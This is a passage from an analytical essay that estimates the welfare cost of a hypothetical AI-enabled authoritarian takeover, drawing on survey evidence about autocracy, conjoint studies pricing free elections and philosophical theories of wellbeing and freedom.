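Zhou (2024), in *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments?*, used vignettes in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States. People in authoritarian countries applied lower standards when they rated how much they trusted their government and how responsive it was. Zhou then compared Beijing with Taipei and examined Taiwan's economic history, and found that fast economic growth explained the lower standards better than authoritarian rule did. If that is right, an AI boom could lead people to rate their government more generously, whether or not it is democratic. But Zhou studied ratings of governments, and people may not lower their standards in the same way when they rate their own lives.

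The evidence on life satisfaction itself comes from Canada, a democracy. *A critique of the econometrics of happiness* (Barrington-Leigh, 2018) argues that some people find an 11-point scale hard to use, and that people with different cognitive abilities use it differently. Correcting for this in Canadian data significantly raised the estimated effects of income and education on satisfaction. An uncorrected estimate can therefore be too small even when nobody is afraid to answer honestly. A larger income effect would also mean that more of the measured harm from autocracy came from lower income, which the master formula already counts.

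None of this shows how far people's standards for their own lives shift after a takeover. Asking how they felt the previous day is a partial check, since whether someone felt worried yesterday doesn't depend on the best life they can imagine. Prati used such questions and found no significant change after shifts to autocracy. This is some evidence that shifting standards aren't hiding a large loss, though fear could distort these answers too.

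### When people believe they are free

Many people in autocracies think their country is more democratic than it is (Yeung 2023, *Overestimation of the Level of Democracy Among Citizens in Nondemocracies*).

Waterschoot and Ryan examined how such beliefs are related to wellbeing in three sets of surveys. In the first, about 55,000 people in 28 European countries rated how democratic their country was from 0 to 10. In every country, people who gave higher ratings were happier and more satisfied with their lives, even after allowing for age, sex and income. They also felt more autonomy, meaning they felt free to decide how to live and made time for what they wanted to do. Once the researchers accounted for felt autonomy, most of the link between perceived democracy and wellbeing disappeared.

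The second set covered 33 countries and added an expert index of democracy. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had average life satisfaction 0.81 standard deviations higher. When the researchers controlled for people's satisfaction with how their democracy worked, that figure fell to 0.36, and the index's link with feeling tense, depressed or lonely almost disappeared.

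The third set covered 92 countries, but only 57 had the repeated surveys needed to track change. Expert scores and public perceptions rose together, but the match was loose and varied between continents. Waterschoot and Ryan suggest that people may call a government democratic because it provides order, growth or public services, and that media and political messages can also influence them. In the earlier results from these 57 countries, wellbeing followed changes in perception more closely than changes in the expert score.

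Suppose a regime abolished democracy while keeping everyone's view of their democracy unchanged, and suppose the figures from the 33 countries are causal. About 44% of the felt loss would remain (0.36/0.81), so the loss in scenario B would shrink from 0.2 points to 0.09, although people would have lost just as much power over their government. Waterschoot and Ryan did not measure the effects of propaganda, so it is uncertain whether AI-controlled news could maintain such a belief.

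The 44% figure is also unreliable. The second survey asked people how satisfied they were with democracy, and general contentment is especially likely to raise answers to that question. The survey analysis controlled for income only relative to others in the same country, so it did not remove differences in wealth between countries. In a preliminary survey of 535 Americans, perceived freedom of speech had no direct link with autonomy or wellbeing, but this is weak evidence about censorship because all of them could speak freely.

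An experiment could test the role of belief better than these correlations do. Researchers could give randomly chosen people access to independent news and see whether they came to view their country as less democratic and whether they became less satisfied. If their view of the country changed but their satisfaction didn't, believing that one's country is democratic would matter less to wellbeing than the surveys suggest.

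Some people report lower life satisfaction even when a regime controls the news. In *Effect of emancipative values on life satisfaction across different levels of democracy*, Barbalat and Franck used data on 76,702 people in 58 countries to study emancipative values, which emphasize personal freedom, equality and autonomy. People who held these values more strongly were less satisfied with their lives in less democratic countries, but the values made no significant difference in more democratic ones. People with such values are also less likely to overestimate how democratic their country is, so persuasion may work least well on the people who would lose most under authoritarian rule.

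This is useful evidence because it compares people who live under the same government. If everyone in a country exaggerated their satisfaction by the same amount, the difference between those who value freedom and those who don't would stay the same. But people who tell an interviewer that they value freedom may be less afraid, and so more willing to admit that they are unhappy. They may also suffer as much from conflict with conservative relatives and neighbours as from the state. Unhappiness under a dictatorship might itself make people value freedom more. The result makes it unlikely that surveys in autocracies miss the whole loss, but it doesn't show how much they miss.

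### Whether to adjust the estimate

Only a rise in reporting bias justifies an upward correction to a WELLBY estimate:

Adjusted loss = measured loss + (extra share of people hiding dissatisfaction × points each hides) + rise in vignette ratings

Suppose, for illustration, that reported satisfaction falls by 0.05 points after a takeover, that an extra 2% of people exaggerate theirs by three points, and that ratings of the imaginary lives rise by 0.1 points. The adjusted loss is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.1, or 0.21 points. It includes no correction for adaptation or persuasion, because people who have adapted or been persuaded really do feel better. An analyst who raised the felt loss to offset these effects and also valued agency separately would count the same harm twice.

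The correction also depends on the method behind the estimate. Prati compared each country before and after a shift, so growing fear could have hidden part of a loss. Loriente compared older and younger people in the same country, so fear that affects both equally cancels out. But if growing up under autocracy permanently lowers what people expect from life, they will rate the same life more highly, and Loriente's method will understate what they missed. The 0.2 points in scenario B came mainly from Loriente's estimate, so that figure needs less correction for fear than the Chinese results might suggest.

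The table applies several assumptions to scenario B. The 14% in the third row is the average rate at which people in autocracies exaggerate their support for the regime.

| Assumption | Points lost per year | DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.20 | 0.029 |
| 2% of people hide three points each | 0.26 | 0.037 |
| 14% of people hide three points each | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Persuasion works as in the 33-country survey | 0.09 | 0.013 |

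The largest figure is about seven times the smallest, almost entirely because of differing assumptions, and this is the main argument against adjusting. An analyst who can add any amount of hidden misery can reach any conclusion, and the studies that included non-political questions give little reason to add much. Misreporting can also make people seem worse off than they are. Andreoni and colleagues found that people expected to report less happiness than they felt after some events. Tannenberg warns that people who think an independent organisation sent the interviewer may exaggerate hardship in the hope of attracting aid.

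Another reason to be cautious about correcting the autocracy estimate for changes in how people use the life satisfaction scale is that estimates for illness and unemployment usually haven't been corrected this way. Correcting only the autocracy estimate would bias comparisons with them. Correcting it for fear of the state would be fair, if someone measured the effect of that fear on answers, because fear of the state has little to do with how a patient rates life after an operation.

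The central value for scenario B should therefore stay at 0.2 points, but the top of the range should rise from 0.5 to about 0.6 to allow for concealment. In scenario C, the central loss of 2 points is a guess about how people would feel rather than a survey result, so it needs no correction for dishonest answers. In scenario A, an analyst who expects skilful propaganda could set the central value below 0.1.

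## Asking people what they would give up for freedom

Life-satisfaction surveys miss losses that don't make people less satisfied. Someone might value their vote even if it has never made them happier, and one way to find out is to ask what they would give up to keep it. Most evidence of this kind comes from hypothetical choices. At most exchange rates, this evidence implies a larger loss than the 0.2 life-satisfaction points a year estimated for scenario B, and a far larger one for Americans.

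### How a conjoint experiment produces a price

A conjoint experiment measures what democracy is worth to people indirectly, by showing them pairs of imaginary societies whose features vary at random and asking which they would choose. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, ran one online with about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each person saw seven pairs. The societies differed in whether they chose their national government through free elections, and in average income, inequality, public health care and whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead. Each description also gave the monthly income that the respondent would personally have there, which makes it possible to calculate a price for democracy.

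Because the features vary at random, societies with free elections are on average the same as the others in every other listed respect. If people choose them more often, elections are the reason. A regression estimates the effects of all the features together:

choice = β(elections) × E + β(income) × Y + other features + pair effect + position effect + error

Here E is 1 if the society has free elections and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is the respondent's own income there as a multiple of the national average. The pair effect restricts the comparison to societies that appeared side by side, and the position effect allows for any habit of picking the one on the left. The price is a ratio:

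Price of free elections = β(elections) / β(income)

In American data from a later experiment, free elections raised the chance that people chose a society by 26.2 percentage points. Extra personal income equal to the national average raised it by 21.0 points. The price of losing free elections is therefore 26.2/21.0, or 1.25 times average income, which is how much extra income people would need to find a society without elections equally attractive. They would receive this income every month they lived there, so the price is a loss per year, as L must be.

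### Prices in eleven national samples

People in the 2023 experiment also rated each society from 0 to 10. From these ratings, Adserà and colleagues estimated how much extra income people would need to make up for losing free elections: 168% of average income in Brazil, 219% in the United States and 236% in France. French respondents would need almost as much, 200%, to give up public health care, while Americans would need 54%.

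Personal incomes in that experiment ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so the team measured the effect of small differences and extrapolated linearly to a tripling of income. They found no sign that people weighed losses of income more heavily than gains, but that result can't establish whether the relationship stays linear so far beyond the data.

In *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of eight countries in spring 2025, except for smaller samples in Argentina and Singapore. In China and India, they surveyed only city dwellers. They offered incomes from about 0.3 to 2.8 times the average and added a feature for how often people are afraid to walk alone at night. The price of free elections ranged from 26% of average income in urban China to 196% in Argentina, and was 125% in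 the United States.

The abstract gives a higher American figure, twice average income, but the main results don't support it. A similar price, 216%, appears only in an analysis of each person's first pair of societies, where the Chinese price also doubles, to 52%. Over all eight pairs, Americans gave more weight to income and somewhat less to elections than in the first pair, perhaps because they got used to comparing the numbers. First answers may be closer to what people care about, or they may be less considered. Estimates based on one pair per person are also much less precise.

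The American price based on ratings was 219% in the first experiment and 110% in the second. Opinion may have shifted in the three years between them, but the second experiment also used a wider range of incomes, a different survey panel and an extra feature. The exact price is unreliable if changes like these can halve it.

The Chinese price is low for two reasons. Free elections raised the chance of choosing a society by only 9 percentage points in China, and extra income equal to the national average raised it by 34 points, compared with 21 in the United States. If Chinese respondents had cared about income only as much as Americans did, their price would have been 42%. The Chinese sample also differed from the country's population in age, gender and education, and correcting for this lowered the price to 18%.

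Trade-offs can also be measured in safety, which doesn't depend on how much people value money. To keep free elections, Americans would accept 46 more nights of fear in every 100, Argentines 98 and Chinese respondents 15. Americans who are "frequently" afraid estimate that they feel that way on about 71 nights in 100, and those who are "rarely" afraid estimate about 22. On these figures, a frequently afraid American would be slightly better off giving up elections to become rarely afraid, because that would mean about 49 fewer nights of fear. A ruler with automated police might be able to offer that trade, though a free society with the same technology might have safe streets too.

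### Converting the prices into log income

Suppose an American on average income would give up free elections for a 125% raise. That would multiply their income by 2.25, so under logarithmic utility the loss of elections is worth ln(2.25), or 0.81 log units. For a Chinese person, the equivalent raise is 26%, so the loss is worth ln(1.26), or 0.23. The American loss is therefore 3.5 times the Chinese one. The rounded figures in the abstract, twice average income and a quarter of it, would give ln(3) = 1.10 and ln(1.25) = 0.22, a ratio of about five.

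The gap is far wider in money than in log units. After adjusting for local prices, the Americans' raise is about $7,500 a month, 21 times the Chinese respondents' raise of about $360. Most of that difference is due to Americans being richer, which log units adjust for.

This conversion uses the compensation formula because some of the prices exceed the average income. The table gives the results for all eight countries and converts them to DALYs per year at GiveWell's rate (2.3 doublings of income per healthy year) and at HM Treasury's main rate (5.2 doublings).

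| Country | Price, % of average income | Log units | DALYs at GiveWell's rate | DALYs at HM Treasury's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 196 | 1.08 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| United States | 125 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Mexico | 104 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| South Africa | 96 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Philippines | 78 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| India (cities) | 58 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Singapore | 43 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
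| China (cities) | 26 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

At GiveWell's rate, 40 years without elections would be as bad for an American as dying 20 years early. At both rates, even the Chinese price exceeds the felt loss in scenario B, which was 0.029 DALYs a year. But HM Treasury uses a lower income coefficient, 0.35, which implies that money matters much less to wellbeing. With that coefficient, the American price is 0.04 DALYs and the Chinese price is 0.01, so the stated loss is about the same size as the felt one. It is therefore uncertain whether people value elections far more than they would feel their absence, and this depends mainly on how much money matters to them.

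The log figures may be too low. They are calculated as if a 125% raise would be enough, but it might not be, because each extra dollar matters less as people get richer. Moving from half the average income to the average raised a society's rating by about half a point, while moving from 2 to 2.5 times the average hardly changed it. If utility is logarithmic and the regression's straight line has the right slope at average income, the American loss is 1.25 log units and the Chinese loss 0.26. An American would then need a raise of about 250%, or exp(1.25) − 1.

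A rougher method does not rely on large raises. Free elections raised ratings by 0.64 points in the United States and 0.26 in China. If doubling a below-average income is worth half a point, elections are worth about 1.3 doublings of income to Americans and 0.5 to Chinese respondents, or 0.89 and 0.36 log units. Plausible values therefore run from about 0.8 to 1.25 log units for the United States and from 0.2 to 0.4 for urban China.

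Prices also rise with income. When the societies on offer gave people below-average incomes, a raise of 20% to 50% of the national average was enough to make up for a lack of elections in most countries. At above-average incomes, it generally took 50% to 100%. Yet elections affected people's choices about equally at both levels. This is roughly what a fixed loss in log units predicts. Under scenario A, material abundance without political power, if machines made everyone ten times richer, compensating for the same loss would take ten times as much money.

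### What the price includes

Each description in these experiments listed pay, street safety and public health care separately from elections, so people did not have to choose elections to get them. The price people put on elections should therefore overlap little with the lost-income term of L. It covers whatever else they want from elections, including the satisfaction of living in a democracy and the power to remove a government. The master formula counts these under felt wellbeing and agency.

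An analyst who uses a conjoint price should therefore drop the 0.2 satisfaction points, since adding them would count the same loss twice. The conjoint price may also include some of the loss from early deaths. The descriptions included whether a country had public health care but not how long people lived, so a respondent could prefer elections partly because they expected better hospitals. Adserà and colleagues acknowledge that people may see elections as a way to protect such things over time.

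People may also imagine things the description leaves out. An Argentine who reads that a country has no free elections might think of the military government that ruled until 1983 and made thousands of people disappear, while a Singaporean might think of an efficient civil service. If so, part of the difference in answers between countries reflects what people expect to happen without elections rather than how much they value voting.

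### Freedoms other than voting

Free elections are only part of what people would lose. Another conjoint experiment, with 12,900 people in Britain, Spain, Poland, Hungary, Sweden, Portugal and Israel in 2024, separately estimated what people would give up for free elections and for each of five other democratic principles. A government could violate those five by censoring critical media, restricting opposition protests, ignoring court rulings, bypassing parliament or bending the law to deal with pressing problems.

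People in every country valued elections more than the other principles. They would give elections up in exchange for 60% of average income in Portugal, 71% in Britain, 90% in Israel, 101% in Spain and 197% in Sweden. They would accept much less for the other principles. Spaniards would give up parliamentary oversight for 43%, and Israelis for 13%. In most of the countries, people would give up the freedom to demonstrate for about 30%.

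Those prices apply to losing one freedom at a time. The researchers also used each person's answers to simulate how large a raise would lead a majority to accept several losses together. In Sweden, a majority would give up elections for a raise of about 300%, but would need about 500% to give up the five other principles combined. In Britain, a 100% raise was enough for elections, while losing the courts, parliament and rule of law together took about 185%. In all seven countries, a majority would need a larger raise to give up the five other principles than to give up elections.

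The price of elections alone suits scenario A best, because people there keep most of their private freedoms but can't change who rules. Scenario B also takes away free media, protest and independent courts. If Britons valued those three together at the same 71% raise as elections, which is probably too low, they would need a 142% raise to make up for losing all four. That is 0.88 log units, compared with 0.54 for elections alone.

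Adding prices in this way assumes that each freedom is worth the same with or without the others, but it may be worth more or less with them. A newspaper that exposes corruption is more useful when readers can vote out the culprits, but if they can't, the newspaper may be their only check. No conjoint price applies to scenario C, because none of the experiments included a society in which the state murders people at random.

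### Whether life satisfaction covers what people want

The price people put on elections could exceed the loss they would feel without them, because life satisfaction leaves out things people care about. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested how well life satisfaction represents people's priorities by comparing it with 126 other aspects of life, including health, family happiness and having one's traditions honoured. They collected more than a million choices from 3,358 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

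People rated their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes, such as four more points of one aspect or five more of another. The team used these choices to estimate how much people value one extra point of each aspect.

An extra point of life satisfaction was worth only about twice as much as a point of the average aspect. Family wellbeing, financial stability and health were typically worth 5 to 20 times the average, and the health of one's children 67 times. If life satisfaction summed up everything people want, a point of it should be worth more than a point of almost anything else. Points may not be the same size for every aspect, but the broad conclusions held when the team measured changes in standard deviations instead.

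This is a reason to doubt that WELLBYs capture everything, but what they miss may not be political freedom. A 2014 study by three of the same economists found high weights for aspects of life related to freedom, along with family, health, security, happiness and life satisfaction. However, it described changes only in words such as "slightly more" and didn't ask people how much of each thing they already had. In the 2025 results, public goods with a global reach ranked in the bottom tenth, as did status and benefits to other people. People may therefore value their own freedom highly and the freedom of strangers much less.

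How much freedom people already have matters because the 2025 study by Benjamin and colleagues offered them changes of only one to eight points. An American who rates their freedom at 85 might give up very little to reach 86 and a great deal to avoid falling to 10. Multiplying the value of one point by 75 would therefore probably understate the loss from such a fall. Conjoint experiments are better suited to this problem because they include options with no elections at all.

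### Choices with real stakes

People also pay for control when real money is at stake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had laboratory participants choose between running a project themselves and handing it to a partner. They first found the point at which each participant considered the two options equally attractive. At that point, each option offered known chances of winning known sums.

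The participants later put a cash value on the same two gambles when neither involved any control. On average, they valued the gamble that came from handing over control about 17% more than the one that came from keeping it. They had therefore given up money to stay in charge, even though being in charge would not improve their expected winnings.

The result suggests that agency has some value apart from its consequences, but the 17% is a share of the value of a small gamble, not of a person's income. Participants also had full control over the project, whereas a voter has a tiny share in a national decision. On the other hand, a laboratory project matters much less than who controls the police.

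Bail is a price for physical liberty. In *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom* (2011), Abrams and Rohlfs used a Philadelphia experiment in which bail amounts depended partly on chance. By observing which defendants paid to get out of jail before trial, they estimated that a typical defendant would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom.

If such a defendant earned $1,000 a month, they would be giving up a third of their income over the 90 days. The payment formula converts this to a loss of −ln(1 − 1/3), or 0.41 log units, which is half of what Americans say free elections are worth. But losing elections is surely not twice as bad as being locked in a cell.

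The mismatch probably has two causes. Many defendants have little cash and can't borrow, so they may pay far less than their freedom is worth to them. Survey respondents don't have to give anything up, so they may exaggerate their attachment to democracy. The bail figure is therefore a reason to treat the American price of elections as a high estimate, but not to replace it.

### Reasons to distrust the prices

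Evidence on other hypothetical choices is mixed. Benjamin and colleagues cite research in which people overstated how much they would pay in total for something, but not how much more they would pay for a better version of it. Asking what people would give up for elections resembles the second kind of question, since they compare two societies with different features. But few people have ever had to decide what a vote is worth to them, while shoppers know roughly what a better product is worth.

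Experiments where people choose between candidates give another reason for doubt. Adserà and colleagues note that many participants tolerate politicians who break democratic rules. The violations are mostly minor, so the results don't contradict a high price for free elections. But a person who would demand triple their income to live without elections might still vote for a leader who gradually abolishes them.

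None of the experiments specified how long the loss would last. Respondents who pick a society without elections may assume that they could move abroad or that elections could return. Permanent rule over the whole world would rule out both, so people would probably give up more to avoid it. An experiment could test this by varying whether the society might become free again within 20 years.

Adserà and colleagues estimated how much each respondent valued elections from 41 personal characteristics, then examined what explained the variation. Country alone accounted for 54% of the explained variation, compared with about 30% for income and safety. Even within the same country, people who believed their fellow citizens were not ready for democracy valued elections less.

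A government that controls schools and news can spread that belief. Some Chinese respondents may also hide a wish for elections, though a conjoint experiment gives them less need to because they can attribute their choice to some other feature. The low Chinese price may therefore reflect what people really want, what the state has taught them to want or what they think is safe to say. People can adapt their preferences to what they are allowed to have, so whether an analyst should accept a price that censorship helped to lower is partly a moral question.

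### Choosing a working value

The average loss across the eight countries in the table, weighted by population, is about 0.43 log units. This is lower than the simple average of 0.61 because India and China have most of the weight. The weighted average is a reasonable central value for scenario A, with a range from 0.2, near the estimate for China, to 1.1, near the estimate for Argentina.

For scenario B, an analyst could assume that the other freedoms together are worth as much as elections. The loss of 0.43 log units for elections corresponds to a raise of about 53%. Doubling the raise to 107% gives a loss of 0.73 log units. This is a guess, because the experiment that priced those freedoms covered only European countries and Israel, and most of the world's people live elsewhere.

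| Exchange rate | Scenario A, DALYs a year | Scenario B, DALYs a year |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| HM Treasury, income coefficient of 1.96 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Same, with an income coefficient of 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

HM Treasury's main rate is the most sensible default of the three. GiveWell's rate makes scenario B almost half as bad as death, but billions of people live under such governments today and few of them seem to think their lives are that bad. The bottom row depends on an income coefficient that HM Treasury chose not to use for its own rate.

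## Deciding whether agency counts when nobody feels its loss

The prices people put on free elections suggest a loss of about 0.12 DALYs a year in scenario A, but those prices come mostly from people who want elections. Some people alive today might grow up not wanting them. Someone who was three when the regime began might now be 40, healthy, receiving $100,000 a year (an illustrative figure) and rating their life at 8 out of 10. They know no vote will ever change who rules, but this has never bothered them and they would pay nothing to change it. If a free society with the same technology would have left them no healthier, richer or happier, the first three terms of L are zero for them, and so is the price they put on elections. Only the fourth term, agency as such, could include a loss.

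Whether this contented subject has lost anything depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually divide the answers into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. The choice between them can decide the result in scenario A, but it makes little difference in scenario C, because terror and hunger are painful and almost nobody wants them.

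### Pleasure and life satisfaction

On a hedonist view, only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for a person, so the contented subject has lost nothing and the agency term would be zero. A hedonist can still fear that scenario A will turn into B or C, but that risk belongs in the scenario probabilities. A hedonist can also call the takeover unjust, since an act can wrong people without making them worse off, but that injustice is not a loss of welfare.

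An analyst who measures everything in WELLBYs gets the same answer. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life-satisfaction theories of wellbeing amount to a kind of desire theory, in which what counts is whether a person's life as a whole is going the way they want. The contented subject's life meets that standard. Using WELLBYs alone therefore takes a side on whether unfelt losses count, even if the analyst chose them only for convenience. The paper rejects such theories as implausible.

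### Desires shaped by the regime

On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they actually get what they want, and believing they have it isn't enough. Suppose the contented subject has a neighbour who wants a say in government, and AI-controlled news has convinced the neighbour that sham elections are real. The neighbour is just as satisfied with life but doesn't have the say they want, and a satisfaction survey would not detect that loss. The contented subject knows the truth and doesn't mind, so they have lost nothing unless there is a reason to discount what they want.

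Desires also change over time. Many adults who would enter scenario A want free elections now. If they stopped caring after 20 years, would the earlier desire still count? People seem to have a stake now in how others will treat them at 70. But few people think a 40-year-old accountant is worse off for not having become the astronaut they wanted to be at six. If only current desires count, a loss of 0.12 DALYs a year that halved every ten years (an illustrative rate) would average 0.04 a year over 40 years. If earlier desires count too, it would stay at 0.12.

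Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from a book first published in 1983, raises the main doubt about relying on what people want. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox. But the fox thinks they are sour only because it can't have them, so its opinion is a poor justification for keeping them away. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences.

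Elster's description of adaptive preferences fits an adult who wanted a vote, lost it and then decided voting was pointless, but not the contented subject, who never wanted one. Nussbaum notes in *Women and Human Development* that Elster treats desires deliberately planted by someone else as a separate problem. So a regime that used AI to make people love it would not, strictly, be giving them adaptive preferences, though Elster's worry about wants that come from the lack of a choice seems to apply at least as strongly.

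Nussbaum also objects that adaptation is often good for people. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, and most people who dream of singing opera settle for something else. A serf who stops hoping for political equality has adapted in a similar way. Saying that only the serf has suffered a loss requires a view about what people are entitled to, which Elster does not supply.

The economist Amartya Sen is concerned with people who have never known anything better. Nussbaum retells his example of a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 45.6% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of widows, who tended to be worse off in health and nutrition. Allocating medical care by those answers would have favored the healthier group.

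The widows show that people can fail to report a serious deprivation, but they are an imperfect parallel. A doctor could have found them ill, and most of the widows would presumably have preferred to be well. It is harder to say what the contented subject has got wrong, because they know they have no power over the government and think this lack of power doesn't matter.

Nussbaum would not let that opinion settle the question. She argues that when people choose basic political principles, a habitual preference for going without political liberties should not count, while an equally habitual preference for having them should. She defends this asymmetry, which can look like fixing the result in advance, by arguing that people who gain certain abilities don't want to lose them again. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, she met women who had lived with severe malnutrition and no reliable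 clean water but had not considered themselves malnourished. After a government programme raised their awareness, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they would not have chosen to go back. Nussbaum thinks people are likewise unwilling to give up literacy and political liberty once they have them.

Nussbaum also considers people who seem to go back to a traditional life. Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted giving up the veil but vehemently opposed a campaign to make all Pakistani women wear one. Wanting a traditional life for oneself is different from wanting the state to remove the choice. Not everything on Nussbaum's list passes the test. People who get used to living close to nature can also get used to living without it, and Nussbaum accepts that this weakens the case for including it.

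It is uncertain whether political power is more like literacy or access to nature. In the cases Nussbaum describes, people mostly became healthier, safer or better educated as well as freer, so their refusal to go back is weak evidence of how much they value freedom alone. A clean test would need people who had moved from a free country to an equally comfortable one without political rights. Professionals who move from European democracies to Dubai come close, and many seem content, but their passports let them leave.

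Nussbaum's argument also gives some reason to doubt that a whole population could be like the contented subject. Nussbaum argues that culture can blunt the desires for security, health and the use of reason but can't remove them, which is why regimes that frustrate them tend to be unstable. AI might keep such a regime in power anyway, but the discontent would continue, and a measure of felt wellbeing would capture at least some of it.

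### Capabilities and objective lists

According to objective-list theories, some things are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. If a share in governing oneself is on the list, the contented subject has lost something. Sen's capability approach leads to a similar conclusion, because it holds that how well people are doing depends on what they are really able to do and be. Sen argues that being unable to get enough food matters in itself, not only because it leaves people dissatisfied.

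The approach values being able to do something, whether or not a person does it. Someone who has never voted still loses an option when voting stops having any effect, just as a person who stays home all weekend is worse off if somebody has locked the door.

Putting agency on a list of things that make a life go well establishes that losing it is bad, but not how bad. Two people could agree on every item and still disagree over whether a year without political power is 0.1% or 20% worse than a year with it. If scenario A gave people more time with their friends or more knowledge than a free society would, and those are also on the list, the gains would count against the loss.

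### Freedom under a kind ruler

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the most direct reason to think that people in scenario A lack something even if the rulers treat them well. Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, starts from the views of Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin. Suppose a person can choose between A, praising the government, and B, campaigning to replace it. For Hobbes, a person is unfree only when something stops them from doing what they want to do. The chance of being unfree is then:

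P(choose A) × P(blocked if A) + P(choose B) × P(blocked if B)

If the state never blocks praise and always blocks campaigns, someone who is equally likely to want either has a 50% chance of being unfree. If they lose interest in campaigning, that chance drops to zero. Berlin found this absurd, because it implies that prisoners could free themselves by ceasing to want to leave. He thought both options must be open, even the unwanted one. The contented subject is therefore unfree if the state would have stopped them from campaigning.

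Pettit's standard for freedom is stricter than Berlin's. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 99% chance the rulers are friendly and would block only 1% of campaigns, and a 1% chance they are hostile and would block them all. The overall chance that they block a campaign is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 2%. Berlin would be satisfied with that, but Pettit would not, because people could campaign only as long as the rulers chose to let them. If a low chance of being blocked were enough, people could make themselves free by flattering their rulers. For Pettit, the chance must stay low even if the rulers turn hostile, which requires protections that the rulers can't remove.

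Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this argument to a superintelligent AI that looks after humanity. Sparrow compares people in its care to a kind owner's pets, which can roam the house only while the owner allows it. Asking people what they wanted wouldn't help, because they couldn't do anything if the AI ignored the answer. The argument concerns the power rulers hold, so it applies just as well to the human rulers in Scenario A.

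Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also apply to a perfectly good and all-powerful God, who would have unchecked power over people, so anyone who accepts it ought to hope that God doesn't exist. Parents have such power over young children, and few people want to abolish it. Luck also imagines a future in which humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. An AI that could overrule them would be better than one that couldn't. Luck concludes that people should want a great deal of freedom, but not so much that the right kind of ruler couldn't stop them from doing something terrible.

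This is a fair objection to treating every loss of freedom as a disaster, but it barely applies to scenario A, because a group that has seized power and made itself irremovable is probably not the right kind of ruler. Luck also says that the good done by interfering must be weighed against people's loss of freedom, which implies that the loss counts for something.

Pettit's theory is about freedom, though, and getting from freedom to welfare takes a further argument. Someone could accept that the contented subject is unfree, and that this is unjust, but deny that it makes the subject's life worse. Part of what is bad about depending on a kind ruler is the risk that scenario A turns into B or C, which the estimate already includes. The agency term should therefore cover only the loss that would remain if the rulers were certain to stay kind.

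### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment tests whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel. In the 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or bringing about world peace. You would forget having entered it, and friendly aliens would run it for everyone else too, so nobody would need you outside. Most people say they would refuse. In a test of Nozick's earlier version, in which people enter for two years at a time, 84% said they would refuse. If only experiences mattered, refusing would be a mistake, so many philosophers have concluded that something else matters too.

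The main reply is that people prefer to keep the life they have. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that this status quo bias is the best explanation for the refusals. Felipe De Brigard told people that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Only 13% chose reality when told that they were in prison there, and about half did when told nothing about their real life. Weijers asked what a stranger who had already spent half their time in the machine should do, and 55% of people favoured the machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that fear of risk may also influence the answers.

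The original test has other problems. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned duties to their families, which are moral reasons rather than reasons about their own good. A cleaner test compares two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in the machine. In a study by Rowland, more than 90% of people said a stranger should choose the real one. But they couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say.

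None of these versions is about political power. A person in the machine is mistaken about nearly everything, while the contented subject knows who rules and has real friends and a real job or hobby. The person in the machine is therefore more like the neighbour who wrongly believes the elections are real. The evidence makes it plausible that some losses count without being felt, but it doesn't show that lost agency is one of them.

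Status quo bias can also affect how people value agency. Nussbaum cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more when they already have it than when they would have to buy it. This may partly explain why Swedes would demand a lot to give up elections and the contented subject would offer nothing to get them, so neither answer is a neutral measure of what elections are worth.

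A better experiment would describe two societies with equal health, income and happiness, only one of which lets people remove their government. Respondents could say which life was better for the person living it, or that the two were equally good. Researchers would tell half the respondents that they had grown up in the free society and the rest that they had grown up in the other. If both halves favoured the free society by a similar margin, status quo bias could not explain the result.

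### The case against a separate term

An agency term lets analysts put their own politics into the estimate. Someone who cares about democracy adds a term for lost votes, but a religious conservative could just as easily add one for lost piety, and a nationalist one for lost independence. Nussbaum's own list has changed with the people consulted. She made property rights much more prominent after hearing how much they mattered to women in India, and added living in relationship with nature because Scandinavian participants insisted on it. The list can respond to evidence, which is in its favour, but it also depends on who takes part. Any single number an analyst chooses will depend on this even more.

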